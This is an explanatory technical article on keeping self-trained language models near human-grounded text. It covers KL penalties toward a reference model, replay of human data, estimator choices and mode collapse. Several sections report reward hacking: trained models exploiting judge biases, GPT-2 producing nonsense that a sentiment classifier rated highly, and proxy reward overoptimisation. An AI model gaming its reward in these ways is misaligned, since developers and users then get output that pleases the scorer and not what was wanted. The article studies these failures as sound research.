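# Keeping self-trained language models close to human data: reference-model penalties and replay of human-written text

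## How a model that trains on its own output drifts, and what an anchor is

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes text by sampling from those probabilities one token at a time. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large collection of text, most of it written by people. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they then train it to reproduce example answers, also written by people in the original setting, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing them. After these two stages, the model imitates human writing more or less well. The human-grounded distribution is the distribution of human-written text, or of a model fitted to such text by supervised training alone.

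A self-training loop then continues training the model on text it generates itself. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for moving to self-generated data. Expert examples are expensive, and they may stop being instructive once a model is as good as the people who write them. The paper's definition of self-improvement requires that the process run without continuing human annotation and that the output of earlier rounds feed later ones. It allows outside components, such as a separate scoring model.

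### One round of the loop

In each round, the model generates one or more outputs for each prompt in a batch, and every output receives a score. The score can come from the model itself, when its developers prompt it to grade answers; from a reward model, which is a second network fitted to people's choices between answers; or from an automatic checker, such as a program that compares the last line of a maths solution with the known result. The developers then use the scores to update the model. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) opens with a simple recipe in which the developer keeps the good solutions and fine-tunes the model on them. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead adjusts the weights so that high-scoring text becomes more probable and low-scoring text less. The next round starts from the updated model.

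*Break Step* (2026) describes a small training loop run on public models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, the model continues 4,200 prompts, a quality filter keeps 2,100 of the continuations, and the experimenters fine-tune a fresh copy of the original weights on those 2,100. Only text passes from one generation to the next, whereas changes in the weights also accumulate when developers keep updating the same weights.

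After the first round, human writing enters a self-training loop only through the prompts and whatever people contributed to the scorer. A mistake or habit that passes the scorer becomes training material, and the next model is more likely to repeat it. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training* uses "drift" for reasoning errors that compound in this way. Here, drift more broadly means any movement of the model's output distribution away from the human-grounded one, whether or not the training score rises. Some of that movement is intended, since a model that solves more problems than its SFT version has also moved. Holding a model in place can therefore limit its improvement.

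### Four kinds of drift

A model that drifts in unwanted ways can exploit scoring errors, lose general abilities, write text that no longer reads as human language, or produce less varied output. Several of these can happen in a single training run.

Scoring errors matter because training maximises a proxy reward, the score, while the designers want something else, the true reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a simple model of the gap when another language model does the grading. The judge's score is the true reward plus a bias term plus noise, where the biases include a liking for long answers and for flattery. Training can raise the score through the bias term alone. The experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) show how hard this is to notice from inside the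 loop. The researchers trained models on the scores of small judge models and checked the results with a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. With judges that scored without reasoning first, the trained models reached nearly the highest possible training score and showed severe reward hacking under the larger judge. With judges that reasoned first, the training score also climbed to nearly its maximum, but the larger judge's score rose too. The training score looked much the same in both cases. (These judges were separate from the trained model, and the "gold standard" was itself a language model.)

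The best-known loss of general abilities comes from RL with a human-preference reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recounts that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, got worse on public language benchmarks during that training. Models trained in a loop on their own data can also lose ability, even in the subject they train on. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports this for R-Zero, a self-play method that generates its own training problems. With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average maths score fell from 49.1 at the third iteration to 42.9 by the fifth. A variant that penalised recycled problems kept improving over all five iterations and reached 52.6, so iterating does not always cause a decline. Self-training does not always harm unrelated skills either. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), RL taught models to write better reflections on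 their own attempts, and their scores on four general benchmarks stayed stable.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the usual example of a reasoning model whose wording stops reading as human language. DeepSeek trained it by RL with automatically checkable answers, and *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that its reasoning showed "poor readability and language mixing", with switches between English and Chinese. The same paper cites work by Jose (2025) on illegible passages in the reasoning of frontier models. Deleting those passages made the models perform considerably worse, so the text was useful to them even though people could not read it. A checker that examines only the final answer does not penalize such text.

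Variety shrinks when the scoring signal favours what the model already tends to produce. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) covers loops that have no reference answers and instead use signals such as the model's own agreement or confidence. If the most common answer counts as correct, each update makes it more common, and correct alternatives become harder to recover. The paper calls this "selection-induced diversity collapse". In *Break Step*, the models lost lexical diversity over the generations at very different speeds, with StableLM-2-1.6B among the fastest and SmolLM2-1.7B the slowest. Those comparisons come from chains that replayed the same random seed, so they may not carry over to loops with fresh randomness.

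### KL divergence in its two directions

To limit drift, or even to report it, researchers need a number for how far one distribution lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same set of possible texts x,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q changes the result, so it is not a true distance, although people often call it "KL distance".

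Let π be the model in training and ρ the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Reverse KL, KL(π‖ρ), is an average over texts that π generates. Forward KL, KL(ρ‖π), is an average over texts that ρ generates, or over human writing if that replaces ρ.

| Case | Reference ρ (A / B) | Trained model π (A / B) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model almost stops giving answer B | 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 0.64 nats | 1.61 nats |
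| The model takes up answer B, which the reference almost never gives | 99% / 1% | 50% / 50% | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |

In the first case, reverse KL is 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.64, and forward KL is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) = 1.61. If the model stopped producing B entirely, reverse KL would rise only to ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while forward KL would grow without limit. In the second case, reverse KL would grow without limit if the reference's probability for B shrank towards zero. Reverse KL is therefore most sensitive to text that the model generates but the reference assigns low probability, while forward KL is most sensitive to text that people or the reference produce but the model has stopped producing.

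Reverse KL and forward KL also need different data. To estimate reverse KL, the developer samples outputs from the trained model, computes each output's log-probability under both models, and averages the differences. Forward KL needs samples from the distribution the trained model is being compared with. When these are human-written examples, minimising the ordinary SFT loss also minimises forward KL, because, as Lambert derives, the loss equals forward KL plus the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model.

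### Two families of anchor

An anchor is any term or data source in training that holds the model near a human-grounded distribution. One kind of anchor penalises the model's distance from a reference model. The developer multiplies the reverse KL divergence between the two models by a coefficient, β, and subtracts the result from the reward. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference. Lambert calls this the most popular form of regularisation and says most implementations of RL from human feedback use it as of 2026.

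The other kind of anchor keeps human-written data in the training mix. Developers can add a loss on pretraining documents, weighted by γ, to the RL objective, as OpenAI did in PPO-ptx, a variant of InstructGPT. They can also replay stored human examples in every round.

These families differ in the same way as the two directions of KL. A reverse-KL penalty acts on what the model generates in response to the training prompts. It is large for gibberish and comparatively small for a model that has settled on a narrow range of human-sounding answers. Training on human data raises the probability of the texts in that data, including those on subjects the RL prompts don't cover, but it makes new gibberish less likely only indirectly, by shifting probability toward the human texts.

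Evaluating an anchor means measuring how much drift it prevents, how much it reduces performance on the target task or on general benchmarks, and how much compute it adds. A penalty requires running the reference model on every output, and training on human data requires extra gradient computation.

KL divergence seems to be a fair measure of forgetting. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who compared several kinds of RL and SFT and found that the loss of earlier abilities correlated very closely with the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one (R² = 0.96). They measured forward KL on prompts from the new task. This correlation does not establish that a reverse-KL penalty would preserve those abilities. The same work found that RL tends towards solutions close to the original model even without a penalty, so an RL run with no anchor is still somewhat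 restrained.

### Where the KL penalty came from

KL control began as a branch of optimal control theory, in which an agent maximises reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior way of acting. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze one copy of it, and trained another copy by RL on hand-written rules of music theory. Their objective was the reward divided by a constant c, minus the reverse KL from the frozen copy. Multiplying this by c gives the reward minus c times the KL, so c is equivalent to β.

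When the network was trained with the music rules alone, without the frozen copy's probabilities, the average log-probability of its chosen notes under the original network fell to −3.65. That is a probability of about 0.026 per note, the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions. The three versions that used the frozen copy's probabilities all stayed above this level over 3 million training steps. Two of them also cut excessive note repetition and followed most of the rules better than the original network did.

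A second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules as strings of characters, worked less well. Jaques and colleagues found that the model could exploit the reward by repeating the one-letter molecule "N" or by writing long chains of carbon atoms, so they added explicit penalties to the reward. Even then, the molecules were simpler and richer in carbon than those of the original network, and the average score for drug-likeness dropped from 0.678 to 0.417. Carbon was already very probable under the original network, and a KL penalty gives little protection against an exploit to which the reference model assigns high probability.

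The move to pretrained language models came with Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, at OpenAI. They fitted a reward model r to people's choices among four continuations of a text and trained GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, on the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

for a prompt x and an output y. Averaged over the model's own outputs, the second term is β times the reverse KL, and the best possible policy under it is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues had several uses for the term. It kept some randomness in the outputs and kept the model within the range of text where the reward model was valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the task definition, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to take care of coherence and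 topic.

They also trained the model without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. The model produced the same string of nonsense for each prompt shown, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly", and the classifier rated it 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness gave more varied nonsense with the same score. Both runs showed the scoring error and the unreadable wording, and the run without the bonus also lost variety. With the penalty, letting the model move further from the reference raised the reward but made the text less natural.

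### The same penalty under AI feedback

When AI systems began to replace human labellers, the penalty stayed. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained Google's PaLM 2 models, now several generations old, on preferences that a language model had supplied. Their objective has the familiar form,

J = E[(1 − β) · r(y|x) − β · KL(π‖π_SFT)]

with π_SFT for the SFT model and β set to 0.05. They describe the KL term as optional and explain that it helps keep the model out of regions where the reward model gives high scores to unnatural language. Recent work has kept the arrangement: *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats a KL-regularised objective as the standard view of RL after pretraining and puts a language-model judge's score in the place of the reward.

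In one dialogue experiment by Lee and colleagues, the rater and the starting policy were the same checkpoint of the smallest PaLM 2 model. The rater scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers used the probability-weighted average of the ratings directly as the reward. Human evaluators preferred the trained model to the SFT model it started from 66% of the time, but this comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. The rater was weak on the summarisation task, where it agreed with human preferences in 62.7% of cases, against 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2. On that task, it also chose the same position in 56% of pairs after the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

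Some drift occurred despite the penalty. Summaries from the models trained with AI or human feedback often ended in extra full stops or spaces, which Lee and colleagues attributed to possible reward hacking. They removed these with a program before showing the summaries to the evaluators.

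## How the KL penalty toward a reference model works

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the model π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖ρ)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, ρ is the frozen reference model, and E is the average over prompts and over π's answers. The formula is the same whether the score comes from a human-preference reward model, an automatic checker or the model itself. The evidence is narrower. Ziegler and colleagues worked with human preferences, the 2025 and 2026 studies of the penalty's details mostly use maths problems with an automatic checker, and none of them ran a loop in which the model grades itself.

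### How a training step computes the penalty

An exact KL would require a sum over every possible answer, so developers estimate it from samples. For each prompt, the training program does the following:

1. It samples an answer from π and records the probability π gave to each token.
2. It obtains the answer's score.
3. It runs ρ over the same tokens, without generating anything new, to find the probability ρ would have given to each.
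4. It takes the log of the ratio at each token, multiplies it by β and subtracts it from that token's reward.
5. It updates π so that answers with an above-average net reward become more probable.

The log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the whole answer, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose π gives three tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, and ρ gives them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 1.10, 0 and −0.69, which sum to 0.41. With β = 0.1 and a score of 1, the net reward is 0.96. The third token raises the net reward slightly, because π gives it a lower probability than ρ does. A single answer can have a negative log-ratio, but the average over π's answers cannot fall below zero.

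### The distribution that training aims for

The best possible π has a simple form. For one prompt, let

π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp[r(y)/β] / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(y) · exp[r(y)/β]

where the sum runs over all answers and Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · ln [π\*(y)/ρ(y)] + β · ln Z. Substituting this for the score in the objective leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

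The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this kind of RL is distribution matching. The developer sets the target distribution by choosing the score, the reference and β, and each update moves the model toward it.

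For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, we multiply the reference probabilities by e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.7 and e³ ≈ 20.1. The products are 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, and dividing them by their sum of 2.38 gives the optimal probabilities.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
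|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At β = 1, a model that always gave answer C would get a reward of 3 and a penalty of ln 20, which is also about 3, for a net value near zero. The reference model has a net value of 0.40, and the optimal model has 0.87. At β = 0.5, the optimal model gives answer C almost nine times in ten, although the reference model gives it only one time in twenty. A high enough reward can therefore make a rare answer common despite the KL penalty.

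If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, that answer stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, because their output layer gives every token some probability. In practice, whether an unlikely answer becomes likely depends on how large its reward is relative to the penalty weight β. An answer with a reference probability of one in a billion needs a reward 20.7 · β higher to become as likely as an answer the reference model is almost certain to give. That difference is 20.7 at β = 1 and 0.02 at β = 0.001.

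An overconfident reference model can also disrupt training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment outside language modelling, with a reference policy fitted to expert behaviour. The researchers kept the policy's average action fixed, at 60% of optimal quality, and reduced only the spread of its actions. As the spread approached zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, and returns collapsed or stagnated.

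The optimum depends on r and β only through their ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This makes a value of β hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues therefore normalised their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs.

The penalty also limits how far the model can drift over repeated rounds. If scores lie between 0 and R, any model that does at least as well on J as the reference has a KL of at most R/β. This bound holds for any number of rounds as long as the reference stays frozen. With scores from 0 to 1, the bound is 20 nats per answer at β = 0.05 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001, which barely constrains the model.

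### The Bayesian reading

Under Bayes' rule, a belief after seeing evidence is proportional to the prior belief times the likelihood of the evidence. The optimum has the same form, with ρ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the match is exact. Maximising J is equivalent to variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian posterior by minimising the reverse KL to it. The reference model supplies the knowledge of how people write, and the reward is evidence about which of those texts are wanted. A smaller β gives that evidence more weight. In the example, the likelihood is 20 times higher for C than for A at β = 1, and about 400 times higher at β = 0.5.

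Korbak and his co-authors use this to criticise the plain RL view of fine-tuning. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, which they call distribution collapse. They consider this a bad aim for a language model because a prompt usually has many acceptable answers. In the Bayesian account, the target is a distribution from the start, and the KL term follows from the derivation rather than being added to correct a flaw in RL.

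The Bayesian analogy is looser for the evidence than for the prior. In Bayesian statistics, the likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose. Here it comes from a score whose errors nobody has modelled, and the developer chooses its weight by hand. The "posterior" is therefore a correct update on evidence that may be wrong. A training loop that resets the reference between rounds also counts the same evidence again each time.

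### Choosing a KL instead of a β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore fixed the distance and let β vary. After each update, their controller computed the relative error

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL

limited it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1 · e. With a target of 10 nats and a measured KL of 11, β rises by 1%. It can never change by more than 2% in one step, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps.

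"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used KL targets of 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text, on 24-token continuations. At a KL of 6 nats, a typical output is about 400 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference (e⁶ ≈ 403), and at 10 nats it is about 22,000 times as probable. The averages per token are only 0.25 and 0.42 nats. For summarisation, the paper used fixed penalty coefficients instead, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

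A target KL sets how far the model may move from the reference, whatever the scale of the reward, while a fixed β lets a stronger reward move it further. Neither guarantees that training reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a small GPT-2 model, using an automatic sentiment score as the reward. They estimated the best reward available at each KL by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the model's reward was still well below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could not run the test at larger KL values because it would have taken too many samples.

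### The same penalty inside direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no explicit KL term and no separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of answers in which someone, or some judge, preferred one to the other. The penalty is still there, because DPO starts from the closed-form optimum and runs it backwards. If π is the optimum for some reward, that reward must be

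r(y) = β · ln [π(y)/ρ(y)] + β · ln Z

Preference models commonly assume that the probability of preferring answer w to answer l is σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the two rewards are subtracted, the unknown term β · ln Z cancels, and what remains depends only on π and ρ. The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the observed preferences:

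−ln σ( β · ln [π(w)/ρ(w)] − β · ln [π(l)/ρ(l)] )

Here β is the KL coefficient from the original objective. If 75% of people prefer w to l, the reward difference is ln 3, and the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of w against l by 3^(1/β). This factor is 9 at β = 0.5 and 59,049 at β = 0.1, so a smaller β again allows a larger departure from the reference.

RL with an explicit KL penalty and DPO share an optimum, but they constrain the model differently during training. RL computes the log-ratio between the model and the reference on text the model currently generates, while DPO uses only the difference between the log-ratios of the two answers in each stored pair. If the probabilities of both answers fall by the same factor, the DPO loss does not change, even though the lost probability has gone to other texts that nobody compared. With limited pairs, a model can therefore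 drift in ways that do not affect the DPO loss.

### Implementations that follow the wrong gradient

The objective says what to maximise, but software has to turn it into a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. For the reverse KL, the correct gradient is the average over π's answers of

ln [π(y)/ρ(y)] · ∇ ln π(y)

The second factor is the direction that makes y more probable, and the first factor multiplies it. Training reduces the penalty, so a positive multiplier lowers the probability of y and a negative one raises it.

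*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examined how widely used training code departs from this. PPO, the RL algorithm behind InstructGPT, subtracts the penalty from the reward as a plain number. GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, adds a penalty term to the loss and differentiates through it. Developers chose GRPO's term, ρ/π − 1 + ln(π/ρ), because it has the same average as the log-ratio and is usually less noisy, but its gradient is different, as the multipliers show.

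| Implementation | Multiplier | When π = 10ρ | When π = ρ/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio subtracted from the reward (PPO) | ln(π/ρ) | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| Half the squared log-ratio, in the loss | ln(π/ρ) | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| GRPO's term, in the loss | 1 − ρ/π | 0.90 | −9 |
| Log-ratio, in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A multiplier of 1 for every answer averages out to no push, because probabilities sum to 1. Putting the plain log-ratio in the loss therefore adds noise without restraining the model. GRPO's term does restrain the model, but its multiplier never exceeds 1, however much more probable an answer is under π than under ρ. It pulls very hard when π has almost stopped giving an answer that is likely under ρ. *A Comedy of Estimators* explains this difference by showing that the term's gradient at each token is that of the forward KL. Developers who thought they were applying a reverse-KL penalty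 were mostly discouraging the model from losing answers, and only weakly discouraging it from adding new ones.

Liu and colleagues prove that half the squared log-ratio gives the correct gradient for the KL penalty when the loss treats a whole answer as one action. When code applies it token by token, the gradient ignores how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. They also warn that a penalty in the loss needs a correction when training updates the model several times on one batch of answers, because after the first update those answers come from an older version of the model. Common code omits this correction, but PPO already applies it to a penalty in the reward.

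#### What the correction changes in practice

*A Comedy of Estimators* compared the implementations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths problems with an automatic checker. Putting the log-ratio in the loss made training unstable at several settings, and putting GRPO's term in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β from 0.05 to 1. Keeping GRPO's term in the loss, as GRPO does, was stable, but subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, subtracting it from the reward raised Qwen's scores by 6% in relative terms on maths tests and by 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's scores rose by 16% on maths and 4% on the science questions. Raising β generally lowered the scores.

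The researchers also tried asynchronous training, in which the machines that generate answers lag behind the weight updates. Without a penalty, these runs became unstable. With β = 0.005, they stayed stable under both PPO's and GRPO's arrangements, and PPO's again scored higher.

Liu and colleagues got a less favourable result for the correct gradient. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models at β = 0.5, ten times the value above, and averaged scores separately over maths and general reasoning benchmarks.

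| Training | 7B, maths | 7B, general | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| RL without a penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| Log-ratio in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| GRPO's term in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |
| Half the squared log-ratio in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |

Adding the log-ratio to the loss had much the same effect as no penalty, as the theory predicts. Half the squared log-ratio kept the model closest to the reference but led to slightly lower scores than GRPO's term. The two penalties that worked each reduced the gain in maths by more than 40% and removed most of the gain in general reasoning.

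The two papers disagree less than their tables suggest. Both compare implementations at equal β, but at the same β the correct gradient restrains the model more than GRPO's, at least once the model has begun to favour its own answers. The extra restraint may help at β = 0.05 but may only do more harm at 0.5. Comparing the implementations at equal KL would separate the quality of the gradient from its strength, and neither paper's main comparison does this.

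The choice of measure can also change which model appears to have drifted less. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, the models trained with GRPO's term stayed closer to the reference in forward KL, which that term reduces, even though they scored worse.

The choice of estimator also affects the KL that developers log. Liu and colleagues compared two bell curves, one much narrower than the other, with a true KL of 1.13 nats. They ran four trials of 10,000 samples each. The plain log-ratio was within 0.01 of the true value in every trial. GRPO's term gave 0.81, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.98, because it depends on rare samples with very large values. A developer who tracks drift with GRPO's term could therefore think a model is closer to the reference than it is, especially once the model's outputs have narrowed.

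### How the objective itself reduces variety

A correct gradient leads to the optimum, and GX-Chen and colleagues argue that at common settings the optimum itself has little variety. Researchers call the result mode collapse, where a model gives one kind of answer although several are equally good. Their argument starts from the ratio of two answers' probabilities under π\*, in which Z cancels:

ln [π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = ln [ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β

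If the reference model considers two answers equally likely, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the higher-scoring one e^(0.1/β) times as probable. That is about 7 times at β = 0.05, and e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³, times at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used. A scorer can easily be off by 0.1, and at the smaller β such an error would decide which answer the model gives.

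*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict this. It proves that a KL penalty avoids mode collapse whenever the reference gives every answer some probability, because π\* then does so too. The proof is correct, but that probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and no one will ever sample an answer that unlikely. Korbak and his co-authors' claim that the penalty avoids collapse also holds only when β is large enough relative to the differences in reward.

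An automatic checker usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1. For two correct answers, the reward term in the ratio is then zero, so they keep the proportions they had in the reference, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a defect because RL can never make an unusual correct solution as likely as a familiar one, but it helps keep a model near human writing. As β approaches zero, π\* approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, and its KL from the reference approaches ln(1/p), where p is the reference's success rate. This limit is about 1.6 nats for a problem that the reference solves one time in five. With no penalty, every mixture of correct answers scores the same, including mixtures of answers with unreadable reasoning.

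When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, they are equally likely at one value of β, and below that value the higher-scoring answer is more likely. In the three-answer example, C becomes more likely than A when β falls below about 1.14. GX-Chen and colleagues tested such a prediction in a small simulation. They calculated that the preference would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

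A forward KL penalty does not reliably preserve variety either, despite its reputation for covering all the likely answers. Its optimum is β · ρ(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three answers at β = 1, this gives about 0.23, 0.12 and 0.65, which puts more weight on C than reverse KL does. At β = 0.5, forward KL puts slightly less weight on C than reverse KL does.

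#### Rescaling the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely in the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer and picks from each batch the good answer z that the reference considers most probable. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β · [ln ρ(z) − ln ρ(y)]

so the less probable an answer is under the reference, the larger its bonus. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the example, with a threshold of 1 and β = 1, B keeps its reward of 1 and C's falls from 3 to 2.61. The optimum becomes 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. B and C are now level, but the method has discarded the information that C scored three times as high.

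In a first test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for each. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run settled on a single number, mostly 1, which the untrained model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. The formula explains only part of the collapse under the ordinary penalty. It predicts that the two numbers keep their original proportions, which a run that settled on 2 contradicts. The near-disappearance of 2 in the other collapsed runs fits the prediction only if the untrained model hardly ever produced 2. Training noise probably caused some of the collapse.

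The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. On open-ended chat prompts, Qwen3-1.7B trained with MARA scored 1.45 on a reward model it had not trained against, compared with 1.28 for the same algorithm without MARA, with standard errors of about 0.10 each. The average number of distinct answers rose from 3.88 to 4.14, which is within the error, and a measure of variety in meaning fell slightly. A forward-KL version of MARA did better on most measures and averaged 4.62 distinct answers. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method.

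*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward causes mode collapse and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome. Without a KL term, the optimum then gives answers probabilities in proportion to their rewards, which for A, B and C would be 0, 0.25 and 0.75. With this change, the KL term only has to keep the model near the reference, and β sets how strongly it does so relative to the reward.

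MARA weakens the anchor. For an answer that scores above the threshold, its bonus exactly cancels the part of the penalty that depends on ρ(y), leaving only a general incentive to vary the output. The reference model still restrains low-scoring answers, but it no longer discourages an answer that reached the threshold by exploiting an error in the scorer.

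## What the penalty prevents when the reward is wrong, and what it does not

A KL penalty depends on how probable an answer is under the trained model and the reference model, not on whether the answer is good. It protects against a faulty scorer only if the answers the scorer badly overrates are improbable under the reference model and their reward is too small to outweigh the penalty. Research on when this holds covers RL and sampling against learned reward models, but not loops in which the model grades itself.

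### True reward rises, then falls

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true reward throughout training, and human judgements are too expensive to collect that often. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model instead of people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, defined the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

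They optimised in two ways. One was RL with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL from the starting model of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the KL grew. Writing d for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

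- best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)
- RL: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are constants for a given proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b with a gold score of a²/4b, so halving b doubles both the distance at which the score peaks and the height of the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats from the start.

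Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different errors. Random noise in the proxy uses up part of the selection pressure, which lowers a but never makes the true reward fall. The decline comes mostly from b, which reflects the proxy's errors on text unlike anything in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

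One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 draws, the top answer by proxy score was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000 draws, the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold score on this prompt fell and then rose, so the smooth curve appears only when scores are averaged over many prompts.

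The KL at the peak does not transfer between methods. RL reached a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and some changes to a model add KL without affecting either score. Within one method, the KL at the peak was more stable, and models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues also estimated what happens when developers collect fresh human feedback and train a new reward model k times during a run. If a and b stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score is b · d · ln k higher than with k = 1. A self-training loop that keeps the same scorer throughout has k = 1, so it gets no increase.

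### The penalty as a way of stopping early

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. In a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty's weight, β. With a larger β, the policy settled closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given KL was the same as without a penalty. They compare this effect to early stopping. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores.

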